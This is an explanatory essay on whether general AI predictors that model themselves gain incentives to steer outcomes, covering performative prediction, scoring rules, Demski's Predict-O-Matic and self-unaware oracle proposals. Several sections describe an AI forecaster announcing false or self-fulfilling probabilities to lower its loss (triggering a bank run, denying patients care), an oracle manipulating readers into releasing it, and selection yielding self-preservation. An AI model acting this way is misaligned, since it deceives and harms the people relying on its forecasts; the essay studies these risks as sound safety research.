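# General predictors that must model themselves and their own deployment

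## Predicting the weather and predicting a world that contains the predictor

A predictor takes in data and assigns probabilities to things nobody has observed yet. Most predictors are narrow, forecasting only rainfall, for example, or the load on a power grid. A general predictor estimates probabilities for questions about any part of the world, including human affairs, and derives them from an internal representation of that world, called its world model. People who work on AI safety often call such systems oracles, meaning AIs that only answer questions. Oracles are attractive, according to *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026), because a system that only reports its beliefs may never acquire the drive to reshape the world that makes other capable systems dangerous.

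A general predictor faces a difficulty that a rainfall model does not, because it is part of the world it forecasts. AI systems, the companies that run them and the answers they give all affect markets, elections and policy, so a system that forecasts those things may have to model itself. Researchers disagree about what follows from this. Their disagreement centers on outcome pursuit, which means choosing outputs for the outcomes they bring about rather than reporting what one expects.

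### The existence argument

Weather forecasting is the best evidence that a system can predict outcomes without pursuing them. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google model that takes in recent atmospheric data and satellite images and produces 64 alternative forecasts for the next fifteen days. Its developers trained it on records going back to 1959 to minimise a single score, which compares the spread of its forecasts with the weather that followed. In the summer of 2026, it beat the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' AI model by roughly 10 percent on upper-atmosphere variables in the first week of the forecast.

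The data, the architecture and the score explain every forecast the model produces, without assuming that it has a goal. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues define a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained in the ordinary way does not, although it would if its developers put double weight on one of the classes. A weather model has no goals by this definition, because its score penalises a missed storm and a missed calm by the same rule.

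The existence argument is that prediction does not require outcome pursuit, because weather models predict well without pursuing outcomes. Fornasiere and colleagues make the same argument with an idealised case, a simulator built on the laws of nature, which shows that "prediction without preference is possible". The inference is valid, since one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that every good predictor pursues outcomes.

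The counterexample is hard to dismiss as a toy, because the atmosphere is notoriously hard to forecast. For decades, the field gained about one day of useful lead time per decade. Rasp and colleagues report a gain of about six hours over a model that Google had published little more than a year before. A deeper network, finer grids and fresher satellite data contributed to that gain, which can be explained without assuming that the model has preferences about the weather. So in this domain, at least, a predictor can become much better without becoming more like an agent.

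The argument leaves open whether some subjects involve a complication that the atmosphere lacks. Fornasiere and colleagues raise one a few paragraphs later, which is that a good model of the world has to cover the consequences of its own estimates if those estimates influence anything. Ignoring these consequences risks systematic error, but taking them into account may give the predictor an incentive to act on the world.

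### What a forecaster of human affairs has to represent

Ask about elections, markets or AI policy, and the world model starts to fill with things that have no counterpart in meteorology.

First, AI systems can be part of what a forecast is about. A forecast of software wages or a chip maker's earnings, for example, depends on what AI can do next year. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters, human and AI, put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems (a famous set of prize problems in mathematics) within the year at only 5 percent, and AI then solved one. The outcome depended almost entirely on the abilities of AI systems, some of them closely related to the AI forecasters that got it wrong.

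The predictor's world also includes its operators, the people who run it, and the use they make of its answers. Alexander hopes that automated forecasters will soon inform AI policy and grantmaking, because the people most involved in AI safety are more willing than politicians to act on a forecast. A grantmaker might ask such a forecaster whether a research programme will produce results by 2028, then read the answer before deciding whether to fund the programme. A world model that omits the grantmaker leaves out one of the main causes of the outcome.

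Finally, the predictor must account for the effects of its own outputs. In an example from Heitzig, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and it will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works, so a confident prediction of success partly fulfils itself.

A world model has self-inclusion when it contains the predictor, its operators or its outputs. Self-inclusion comes in degrees, and much of the later dispute depends on distinguishing them. Suppose a company runs a forecasting system called Alder.

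The mildest degree is a third-person description. Suppose someone asks Alder, "Will Alder finish above the median professional in next summer's forecasting tournament?" Alder can answer using its past scores, its maker's budget and its rivals' progress, just as it would for a question about a competitor. It does not need to represent Alder as the source of the answer.

Self-location goes further and means representing which system in the world model is computing the answer. It matters for a question such as "Will the system answering this question still be in service at the end of 2027?" Suppose the world model contains ten forecasting systems, of which two will almost certainly close by then and eight will almost certainly stay open. A predictor that has no information about which of the ten it is can do no better than answer 0.8. If it can identify itself as Alder, it can answer close to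 0 or close to 1, depending on whether Alder is one of the two, even though its information about each of the ten systems hasn't changed.

The fullest degree of self-modeling is a causal model of the effects of one's own output. A predictor needs such a model to answer the question "If this system publishes a probability of 0.7 that a certain bank will fail this month, how likely is the bank to fail?" Depositors may read the figure and withdraw their money, so the answer has to account for the figure's effect. A predictor could in principle have an accurate model of how Alder's announcements affect depositors and still lack self-location, because it doesn't know that it is Alder.

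### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In both the bank case and the startup case, let p be the probability that a predictor announces for an event, and let the reaction function g(p) be the probability of the event once people have heard p and reacted to it. An announced probability is a self-consistent answer if it is still correct after the reaction, that is, if g(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of g. Heitzig writes the same condition as P(B | A, answer = p) = p, where B is the event and A is whatever the question takes as given.

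The reaction function g(p) treats the announced number as set from outside, so it captures only the effects of announcing that number. Alexander shows why this matters with an example from politics. The answer to "If the Democrats win, will the economy be bad?" may be yes merely because a bad economy helps them win, which leaves open whether their winning does any harm. Similarly, a published 0.7 for the bank might be correlated with failure because weak accounts can cause both. The reaction function excludes that correlation and covers only what depositors and others do once they see the number.

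For the weather, g is constant. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7, it stays 0.7 whether the forecaster announces 0.1, 0.7 or 0.9, because people's responses to the forecast don't affect the rain. A frost warning may lead growers to heat an orchard, but the effect on a regional forecast is negligible. A constant reaction function has exactly one self-consistent answer, the ordinary forecast, and a weather model can find it without representing how people respond.

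Now take a local ballot measure whose supporters give more money and time when it looks likely to pass, and suppose that

g(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p.

Suppose the measure has a 20 percent chance if the forecaster announces that it is hopeless, a 60 percent chance if the forecaster announces that it is certain, and a chance that rises linearly between the two. Suppose also that it would have a 25 percent chance if no forecast appeared. Then 0.25 is correct as long as it is not published. If the forecaster publishes it, the chance becomes 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.30. If the forecaster publishes 0.30 instead, the chance becomes 0.32. Each correction closes 60 percent of the remaining distance to the point where the forecast equals the resulting chance. At that point p = 0.2 + 0.4p, so 0.6p = 0.2 and p = 1/3, which is the only forecast that is still correct once people have heard it.

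A higher prediction can also make the event less likely. An outbreak warning, for example, makes people careful, which lowers the real risk. If g(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, the self-consistent answer is 0.4. A curved reaction function can have several self-consistent answers, as in Heitzig's startup story.

The ballot measure also shows what outcome pursuit would look like in a system whose only output is a number. Suppose we grade the forecaster by the Brier score, the squared difference between the announced probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. When g is constant, announcing the true probability gives the best expected score. With g(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p, however, the expected score is 0.2 + 0.2p², which is lowest at p = 0. Announcing 1/3 is honest and gives an expected score of about 0.222. Announcing 0 is false, since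 the measure still passes one time in five, but it gives a better expected score of 0.2 because the low forecast discourages supporters and makes defeat easier to predict. A predictor that announced 0 for that reason would be choosing its output for the sake of the outcome. Whether any realistic training process would produce such a predictor is contested.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

This problem would matter only in theory if AI forecasters were poor. Readers ignore a forecaster with a bad record, and a forecast that everyone ignores has a flat reaction function, like the weather's, because it doesn't change the outcome. A more skilled forecaster can change outcomes by announcing its forecasts, because people act on them.

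The best AI forecasters now have that skill. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points per question. By spring 2026 their lead was 1.25 points, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts it at 0.26 points for the summer, far too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The professionals still have some advantage as individuals, with four of the ten finishing above every bot and six placing in the top ten, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 bots, rather than just the best ten, trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

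In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported a similar result against superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, also found AI agents in five of the top ten places of the Metaculus Cup that August. De Neufville works with one of the AI forecasting companies, which is a reason for some caution, but had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people.

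There is less evidence on how well AI forecasters answer the kind of question that self-inclusion raises. About a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), and according to Alexander they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought that AI forecasters still trailed the top human forecasters on conditional questions. A reaction function is made up entirely of such questions, one for each number the predictor might announce, and the answers must also be causal. The institute is now studying causal forecasts with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because an experimenter can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows, which is impossible with a real election.

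Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists the probabilities given by three AI forecasting companies, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community, and includes the reasoning behind the AI figures. Anyone with a stake in the events can already read these forecasts. How strongly such readers react is much harder to say, and the slope of g is unknown for most questions.

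### The question and three answers to it

Weather models show that a system can predict outcomes without pursuing them. But a weather model never has reasons or opportunities to pursue outcomes, and the narrower question that remains is whether a general predictor gains them by having to model itself.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that an oracle graded on accuracy has an incentive to use its answers to steer events and make the world more predictable. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* looks for safety in a world model with no concept of "me", so that the system could describe AI forecasters in general without identifying itself as one of them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that a predictor can even have a causal model of its own outputs and forecast their effects while remaining disinterested, as long as training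 never rewards or selects it for those effects.

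## The view that self-inclusion gives a predictor outcomes to choose between

Unlike a weather forecaster, someone forecasting human affairs sometimes has to choose between two forecasts that would each come true, because people's reactions can make either one correct. Those who think self-inclusion is dangerous start from this choice. They argue that a predictor needs some way to pick an answer, and if different answers lead to different futures, the way it picks also determines which future happens.

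### The parable of the Predict-O-Matic

Much of the discussion goes back to a short story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019). A start-up is building a machine that will predict everything from the weather to politics, and its founder expects every household to use it. An intern objects that the machine can't be a passive observer, because stocks will rise if it predicts a rise and many people will vote based on its forecasts. Several predictions may each be accurate if announced, so the machine will need a way to choose one. The founder refuses to build in human values, since nobody would trust a forecaster that steered the future to suit its makers. The machine will instead give whichever answer has the lowest expected error.

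The founder thinks this rule is neutral, but the intern realizes that it favors whichever future is easiest to predict. Some easily predicted futures are terrible. The intern keeps thinking of Orwell's boot stamping on a human face forever, which would score well because it is "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error".

Another character, an engineer, is unsure how the machine would handle such cases, because it keeps probabilities for events and doesn't treat its answer as separate from the event it expects. A mathematician points out that the learning algorithm only moves the machine's outputs closer to what happened, so it might never settle on a self-fulfilling prophecy and could keep cycling between predictions instead. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, in which traders can profit by causing surprises. Near the end, the narrator is a cluster of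 connections inside the machine that has begun to think strategically. The learning algorithm keeps the cluster because it supplies useful information, which gives the cluster some room to influence the outputs for other purposes. Demski did not endorse any of the characters' theories, and meant the ending partly to suggest that none of them was right.

The story contains several mechanisms. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* separates them and matches them with actual cases. The mechanisms need different assumptions, so an argument for one is not an argument for the others.

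A prediction can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating whenever its audience reacts to it. In 2014, a forecast that Ebola might reach 1.4 million cases by early 2015 helped trigger the international response that kept the number far lower. James Comey, the FBI director during the 2016 US election, later acknowledged that expecting Hillary Clinton to win was a factor in his decision to send Congress a letter about her emails days before the vote. In 1954, Herbert Simon showed that an election pollster can always find at least one prediction that the result will confirm and that leaves the winner unchanged. There may also be predictions that the result will confirm even though publishing them changes the winner. A scrupulous pollster who knew of both kinds would still have to choose which to publish.

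The push towards predictable futures also requires a procedure that picks the answer by its expected accuracy. The economist's mechanism, by contrast, rewards a trader for making the world less predictable to everyone else. If a market puts an event at 5 percent, a trader who can cause the event can buy a contract for 5 cents, bring the event about and collect a dollar. Before Michigan's 2018 Senate race, an unknown pollster published a survey showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of the sitting senator, and the price of a bet on the senator fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. A political scientist who investigated suspected that users of the betting site had invented the poll, mostly as a prank but partly to move the market. The strategic cluster requires the strongest assumption, that training builds something with goals of its own, which may have nothing to do with accuracy.

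The argument that self-inclusion is dangerous depends on an audience that reacts to predictions and a predictor that picks its answers by their expected score, not on the market or the cluster.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, make this argument about oracles. Even an oracle that is perfectly sealed off can affect the world through the people who read its answers. For example, if it predicts that a stock will rise, investors might bid up the price. The worst questions to ask, in their view, are those where the oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely just by naming it, because then it is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it". They model the oracle as an agent that maximises its reward, and they assume that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. They chose these assumptions as a worst case, reasoning that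 a design that is safe against such an oracle will also be safe against a milder one. Because the model assumes that the oracle maximises reward, it is not evidence that a predictor would do so.

### A bank with two correct forecasts

A predictor could cause harm without making a false statement. Suppose a bank will fail with probability 0.4 if the announced risk is below 0.5, but announcing a risk of 0.5 or more starts a run that raises the probability to 0.95. Then 0.4 and 0.95 are both self-consistent answers.

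The Brier score, however, does not treat them equally. If the predictor announces p and the event then has probability g(p), the expected loss is

(p − g(p))² + g(p)(1 − g(p)).

The first term is the forecast's error, and the second is the uncertainty that remains even when the forecast is exactly right. A rain forecaster can reduce only the error, but the bank's forecaster can also reduce the uncertainty by changing what happens to the bank. Both self-consistent answers have zero error, so their losses are 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. No other announcement has a loss below 0.0475. A predictor that minimises the loss it will actually receive therefore announces 0.95, which makes the bank's chance of failure 55 percentage points higher than if it had announced 0.4.

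This would be hard to detect from the predictor's record. If it announced 0.95 for a hundred such banks, about 95 would fail, and its calibration (the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) would look excellent. Changing the scoring rule would not help either. The logarithmic score, which is closely related to how developers train language models, gives an expected loss of about 0.67 for announcing 0.4 and 0.20 for announcing 0.95. Hudson (2025) makes the general point in *Joint Scoring Rules* that strictly proper scoring rules give better expected scores when the distribution of outcomes is more extreme, so a forecaster who can influence the outcome has an incentive to make that distribution more extreme.

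The incentive favors predictable outcomes, which are sometimes good for the bank. If the bank had only a 2 percent chance of failing without a run, announcing 0.02 would give an expected loss of 0.0196, and the same predictor would keep the bank open. With these figures, it protects any bank whose risk without a run is below 5 percent and ruins riskier ones, a policy that nobody who chose the Brier score would have intended.

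Heitzig concludes from such cases that people should worry about how an oracle chooses among self-consistent answers, rather than about the influence of its answers. People consult an oracle to be informed, and so to be moved by what they learn, but a capable system could learn to bend any rule for choosing towards outcomes it happens to favor. In the startup story, announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 makes the announced figure true, with Brier losses of 0.09, 0.16 and 0.09 respectively. Accuracy rules out 0.8 but leaves the other two tied, so whatever breaks the tie, however trivial, determines whether the founder will probably fail or probably succeed. Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of values under a fixed rule.

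This diagnosis fits the bank and the startup better than it fits the ballot measure, where g(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p and the only self-consistent answer is 1/3. An oracle that must give a self-consistent answer has no choice there, but one that minimises its expected loss still announces a false 0. So a loss-minimising predictor can choose whether to report honestly and, if there are several honest reports, which one to give.

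### Why the best-scoring answer can be false

A proper scoring rule is designed to reward honesty, but it makes honest reporting optimal only if the forecast can't affect the event. Otherwise, it may reward a false report. Most of the theory takes for granted that the forecast has no effect, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), which cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states the assumption explicitly.

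The ballot measure shows what goes wrong without it. Suppose the forecaster starts at the honest answer, 1/3, and shades the figure down slightly. The error is squared, so a small error costs almost nothing. The lower figure also makes defeat more certain, which reduces the remaining uncertainty straight away. In terms of calculus, the expected loss changes with p at the rate

2(p − g(p)) + g′(p)(1 − 2p),

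where g′ is the slope of the reaction function. At a self-consistent answer the first part is zero, which leaves g′(p)(1 − 2p). For the ballot measure, this is 0.4 × 1/3, or about 0.13, so the forecaster gains by going lower, and continues to gain all the way to 0. If the measure started from a stronger position, say g(p) = 0.4 + 0.4p, the honest answer would be 2/3 and the best-scoring one would be 1.

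The same expression shows that honesty is rarely optimal. It is zero only if g′(p) is zero, meaning that a small change in the announcement has no effect, or if p is exactly 1/2. With the Brier score and a smooth reaction function, no other self-consistent answer strictly between 0 and 1 can score best.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that proper scoring rules can give forecasters an incentive to manipulate the outcome of a yes-or-no question. The most general results are in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023). The paper considers an expert, human or AI, who knows how people will react to each possible forecast and picks the forecast with the best expected score.

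They first prove that, for any strictly proper scoring rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some reaction function has that probability as its only self-consistent answer yet gives a better score to another forecast. This holds even when a change in the forecast always produces a smaller change in the event's probability. They also prove that such cases are typical. Under fairly mild conditions, if a smooth reaction function is drawn at random, then with probability 1 no self-consistent answer strictly between 0 and 1 is optimal. The argument generalises the calculation for the ballot measure. Such an answer can be optimal only if a particular product is exactly zero, which almost never happens in a random draw.

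The best-scoring forecast can be further from the truth when the forecaster has more influence. For a yes-or-no question scored with the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the gap between the announced and the true probability is at most half the maximum slope of the reaction function. The ballot measure reaches this limit, since its slope is 0.4 and its two probabilities, 0 and 0.2, differ by 0.2. A forecast that few people read might have a slope closer to 0.02, which would limit the gap to one percentage point. So for many questions, the incentive to misreport exists but is too small to matter. The bound doesn't apply to the bank, because the bank's reaction function jumps at 0.5 and has no maximum slope.

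They also ran simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated linear reactions. In the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the self-consistent forecast, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. They conclude that errors of more than 5 to 10 percent are common in this setting. The reactions were randomly generated rather than sampled from real audiences, so the results don't show how large the errors would be in practice.

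A better scoring rule can partly fix this. For yes-or-no questions, if the slope of the reaction function has a known bound, some scoring rules bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honesty. But these rules make the stakes very uneven. An expert might stand to gain or lose millions of dollars over forecasts near 2/3 and a few cents over forecasts near 1/2, and an AI trained on such a rule might forecast badly where the stakes were low. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that achieves this degree of honesty has the same defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honesty, and when the forecaster's influence is small, the remaining error grows at least in proportion to that influence.

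Even a successful repair would not solve Heitzig's problem. When a yes-or-no question has several self-consistent answers, the repaired rule still favors either the highest or the lowest of them. The expert would then report almost honestly but still have a strong incentive to bring about one future rather than another.

### Searching for an answer and inferring one

All these results concern a predictor that picks the answer with the best expected score, but a system can be an excellent predictor without choosing its answers that way.

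A searching predictor estimates how accurate each candidate answer would be if the predictor announced it, then outputs the one with the highest estimate. This requires a causal model of the effects of its own outputs and a further step that compares the candidates. An inferring predictor estimates what will happen and reports its estimate. It may take into account that it will give an answer and that people will react to it, but it treats that answer as one more fact to estimate and does not compare possible answers by how accurate they would be.

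The two predictors could have the same world model, including the same knowledge of depositors. The searching predictor would announce 0.95 for the bank whatever it had announced before. The inferring predictor's answer would depend on which forecast it expects to give. If its past forecasts for similar banks were low and it expects to give another low one, it will infer that depositors will stay calm, and it will report 0.4. If it expects to give a high one, it will infer a run and report 0.95. It doesn't choose either answer for the sake of the outcome, so it doesn't engage in outcome pursuit, although its answer may still ruin the bank.

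Oesterheld and colleagues describe a family of learning procedures that behave in this way. The learner takes the probabilities produced by its last forecast as given, moves its next forecast towards them and repeats, rather than choosing a forecast and its consequences together. Under suitable conditions, the forecasts settle on a self-consistent answer, as in the ballot measure example, where they climb from 0.25 to 0.30 and on towards 1/3. If there are several such answers, arbitrary factors such as the starting point determine which one the learner reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an AI trained like this could be safer because it would not choose among self-consistent answers to further any goal.

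A hospital example from Hudson shows how differently the two kinds of predictor can behave. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the care cuts the risk from 90 percent to 20 percent. No forecast is self-consistent, because a forecast above 70 percent brings the risk down to 20 percent, and any other forecast leaves it at 90. A predictor trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its error, keeps moving back and forth across the threshold. A searching predictor settles on exactly 70 percent, the highest forecast that does not trigger the extra care. Its expected Brier loss is then 0.13, whereas any forecast that triggered the care would give a loss above 0.41. The patients would go without care that would save most of them, because the predictor can forecast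 their deaths from below the threshold more accurately than their survival from above it.

Much therefore depends on whether real predictors search. John_Maxwell (2019), replying to Demski's story in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that they would not do so by default. Maxwell imagines a stock analyst who thinks that a company is overvalued and is about to publish a column saying that it still will be in a month. The analyst realises that the column would make investors sell, which would make it wrong, and so looks for a different column that would remain true after publication. The check and the search are extra steps beyond forecasting the share price. In Maxwell's view, a program that only maps data to predictions would not perform them without additional machinery.

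An engineering argument also supports Maxwell. To search over answers, a system must already contain a component that can predict what would follow from each one, and a designer who had built that component would have a simpler system by using it directly. But this shows only that a designer would have no need to add a search. Nobody writes the procedures inside a trained network by hand, so the argument can't rule out that training would produce a search.

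A predictor that doesn't search over outcomes can still give harmful answers. In a comment on John_Maxwell's post, Vanessa Kosoy describes a predictor that learns how often two outcomes, A and B, occur, and whose model wrongly treats its predictions as having no effect. When it predicts A, A happens 99 percent of the time. When it predicts B, B always happens. It predicts each outcome as often as it currently estimates that outcome to occur. If it starts by predicting B half the time, B will happen 50.5 percent of the time, so it learns to predict B slightly more often, which makes B slightly more common still. Eventually it predicts B every time and is always right. Its predictions have moved the world to the more predictable outcome, although it never compared the two outcomes or modeled its own influence.

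Demski, commenting on the same post, gives a version in which a person often asks the machine what they are going to do and then tends to do it. The predictions make the person's habits more regular, the machine learns those habits, and its next predictions make them more regular still. Demski adds that a predictor good enough to foresee this process might go straight to its end result. The predictor would then do part of the search for a self-fulfilling answer, even though nobody had built a search into it. The distinction between search and inference is therefore less sharp in a learning system than in theory.

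The case for danger is strong if the predictor searches for answers that would lower its loss. The scoring rule and the audience then give it an incentive to choose among futures, even if the system isn't malicious and nobody programmed it badly. But the search is an assumption, which Armstrong and O'Rourke adopt as a worst case and Oesterheld and colleagues build into their definition of the expert. Training that lowers a model's loss doesn't have to produce a model that searches this way. Hudson lists several ways it might, and whether it does is an empirical question.

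In principle, the bank example could help show whether a predictor is searching or inferring. Suppose a predictor has been announcing 0.95 for such banks, then learns that the risk without a run has fallen from 0.4 to 0.02. A searching predictor would switch to 0.02, which now has the lower expected loss. An inferring predictor that still expected to announce 0.95 would keep doing so, because its forecast of a run would still be correct.

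## The view that a predictor can describe itself without knowing it is itself

A predictor needs a model of the effects of its own answers to search for the answer that will score best. One way to prevent this search is to label nothing in its world model as "me". The predictor could still know a great deal about AI forecasters, including the one it is. It would lack only self-location, the knowledge of which forecaster it is.

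Two blog posts from 2019 develop this idea. Steven Byrnes, then new to AI safety, proposed building such a predictor on purpose, while John_Maxwell argued that ordinary machine learning would produce one anyway. Commenters objected to both posts. Byrnes soon dropped his proposal. Maxwell had already thought of one way such a predictor could fail, and he followed up with a post describing several such failures.

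### An oracle with no concept of "me"

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes calls a system self-unaware if its world model does not specially flag the system itself, any part of it or any of its effects. Developers would train such a system by self-supervised learning, hiding parts of a dataset, such as the text and video on the internet, and training the system to fill in the gaps.

Byrnes imagines the system running on a supercomputer in Mexico. From news stories, its world model may come to include an AI project that uses this supercomputer. The system will not conclude that the project is "me", because its world model contains nothing for the word to refer to. Similarly, while the system learns from anthropology texts, its world model has no record that it is doing so. Byrnes compares this to Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is", and holds that no amount of third-person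 information can produce a first-person perspective.

The comparison holds logically, since complete information about all ten forecasting systems in the earlier example did not determine which one was answering. But a real computer can leak other kinds of information. For instance, if the result of a calculation depends on which of two processes finishes first, it reveals something about the hardware. Byrnes would therefore label some variables as part of the world model and others as self-knowledge, and look for a formal proof that the two never mix.

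Such a system does not represent itself as having inputs or outputs, so it can't treat a question as a question, and ordinary code has to query its world model instead. To find a cure for cancer, the code searches the world model for the most probable scenario in which someone discovers one within ten years. The scenario might describe a university scientist who combines a certain immune therapy with a certain blood therapy. The code writes this to disk, and people read it and try the combination. The world model never represents the writing or the reading as something the system does.

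This is why Byrnes thinks the system could not plan to preserve itself or manipulate people. Its world model would have to represent that switching off a certain machine would end its own computation, or that its output affects a reader's behavior, and it contains neither link. Byrnes worries more about omissions. The system might describe a scenario in which cancer disappears but leave out, as an irrelevant detail, a plague that kills everyone. Byrnes would therefore ask follow-up questions about lifespan and the environment, reasoning that the answers might be mistaken but would not be manipulative.

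The second question, about Alzheimer's disease, is harder than the first because newspapers have by then widely reported that the oracle in Mexico cured cancer. The system may produce a scenario in which the scientists in Mexico consult their oracle again, and to complete it, the system has to predict that oracle's answer. Byrnes noticed that this could go wrong if the world model represented the oracle in Mexico as manipulative, but dismissed the possibility as "a bizarrely specific modeling error that came out of nowhere".

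Byrnes also withdrew one of the post's main examples after a commenter objected. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Byrnes had called it a clear case of a self-unaware system, since it would never arrive at the statement that it was a hypercomputer running Solomonoff induction. Byrnes's correction was that the method chooses a predictive program, and it is far from obvious that this program has no concept of itself. The same problem applies to neural networks. Developers understand the training algorithm well, and it has no self-concept, but the safety claim is about the trained network.

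### The dualist predictor

John_Maxwell calls today's learning algorithms dualists, after Descartes's division between mind and matter. An algorithm given data about itself looks for patterns in them as it would in any other data. Similarly, people have brains but must study them to learn how they work. A predictor may therefore learn that there is a machine whose forecasts tend to be accurate without giving that machine a special place in its world model. Maxwell suspects that giving it one would require special code to find the predictor in its own model and treat it differently, which Maxwell calls an "ego".

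Maxwell imagines that such a predictor models most of the world coarsely and whatever matters most in detail. If a question's answer depends on the predictor's own next forecast, it models in detail a predictor that is modeling a predictor in detail, and so on without end. It may run out of computing power, or a monitoring process may detect the waste and substitute a cruder model, such as a summary of the predictor's record.

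Maxwell also argues that the predictor can't use its answer as an input, because it has not produced the answer yet. It may even predict that it will not make the prediction it is making, and nothing in the program would detect the contradiction.

In the ballot measure example, where g(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p, the resulting error is small. Suppose Alder is a dualist whose world model contains a forecaster called Alder that will probably announce 0.25. It calculates that the measure's chance will then be 0.30, and announces 0.30. That announcement makes the true chance 0.32, so the forecast is off by two percentage points. The error is far larger in Hudson's intensive care unit. If the predictor expects the unit's forecaster to announce a 90 percent risk of death, it also expects the extra care that follows, so it announces 20 percent. Because the announced risk is low, the patient doesn't get the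 extra care, and the risk stays at 90 percent.

Abram Demski replied that no time travel is necessary. A predictor whose answers have been fairly stable can use its past answers to make a good guess at its next one, just as it would for another forecaster. It loses this ability only when its answers change too fast for it to learn the pattern.

### Would training keep the self out?

The most direct objection to Byrnes rests on errors like these. A commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* pointed out that anyone trying to predict the world often does better by knowing that they affect it. The commenter accepted that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but thought that nobody knew how to build one or how to tell in advance whether a system would be one. Byrnes replied that an oracle is supposed to answer questions, not think through the effects of its answers. He hoped that the right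 kind of training would settle on a model unable to connect its own processing with the world, even where the connection was obvious, but he described this goal more than a way to reach it.

Whether training favors self-knowledge depends partly on where the data come from. Lukas Finnveden, replying to Maxwell, observed that training keeps whatever lowers the error, whether or not the result is a dualist. Suppose developers let a predictor make forecasts, wait to see what happens and then adjust it. If the forecasts influence events, a version that happens to model its own influence correctly can find self-consistent answers, and its forecasts will come true more often than a dualist's. Finnveden illustrated this with a crude learning rule that changes the predictor at random, making bigger changes after bigger errors. The changes stop only when the predictor's forecasts come true, so Finnveden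 expected the rule to produce a predictor that searches for self-consistent answers.

Finnveden agreed that the argument fails if developers fix the data beforehand, because a forecast then can't change the result it has to match. Maxwell replied that the post was about fixed data, and that training on live outcomes is closer to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions. But Finnveden pointed out that developers who overlooked the influence of their forecasts could train on live outcomes and believe they were doing ordinary supervised learning. Maxwell also acknowledged that a fixed data set containing the predictor's old forecasts and their results might teach it to make more self-fulfilling ones. So the exchange supports a narrower claim than Maxwell's original one, namely that dualism is a reasonable default for a predictor that learns from a fixed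 archive, but not for machine learning in general.

Selection can also produce self-preservation in a predictor that has no self-concept and so cannot plan its own survival. Another of Byrnes's commenters gave the example of evolution, which has no knowledge of itself but has produced creatures that preserve themselves. Byrnes answered by distinguishing three cases: a system may occasionally preserve itself by chance, do so by chance and then repeat what worked, or plan to do so from the start. Bacteria are in the second category, and Byrnes put the self-unaware oracle in the first. A further comment explains how an oracle could move to the second. If several prediction projects have different biases, and some biases make people less likely to shut a project down, the surviving projects will tend to have those biases even if no predictor has any notion of survival.

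### The argument from simplicity

The commenter evhub argues that a network trained on a fixed archive could still acquire an ego, because machine learning tends to favor simple functions. If the training data contain so much about the predictor that the network has to model it, the network holds the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in its description of how the predictor makes predictions in the world. A network that used one mechanism for both jobs would be simpler. In evhub's view, that shared mechanism would already be the ego that Maxwell thought would need special code.

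Maxwell compared this to expecting the compression program zip to compress its own source code especially well because it "already knows about itself". The comparison doesn't quite work, as evhub explained. Programmers wrote zip's code, which is not part of what zip compresses. In a language model such as GPT-2, training determines nearly everything about how the model predicts, so both copies of the information are part of what training tends to simplify.

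Maxwell then suggested hiding some of a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and asking the network to predict them from the others. It would do terribly, which seems to show that it has no special insight into itself. But evhub thought this was the wrong test, because a network can understand its own predictions well without knowing its weights, just as people can know themselves well without understanding their brains.

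The two never agreed, and Maxwell's last reply was that a predictor might model itself unusually easily without recognizing itself as an entity. A person who sees similar staplers around an office will assume that they all work the same way, but need not think that they are all the same stapler.

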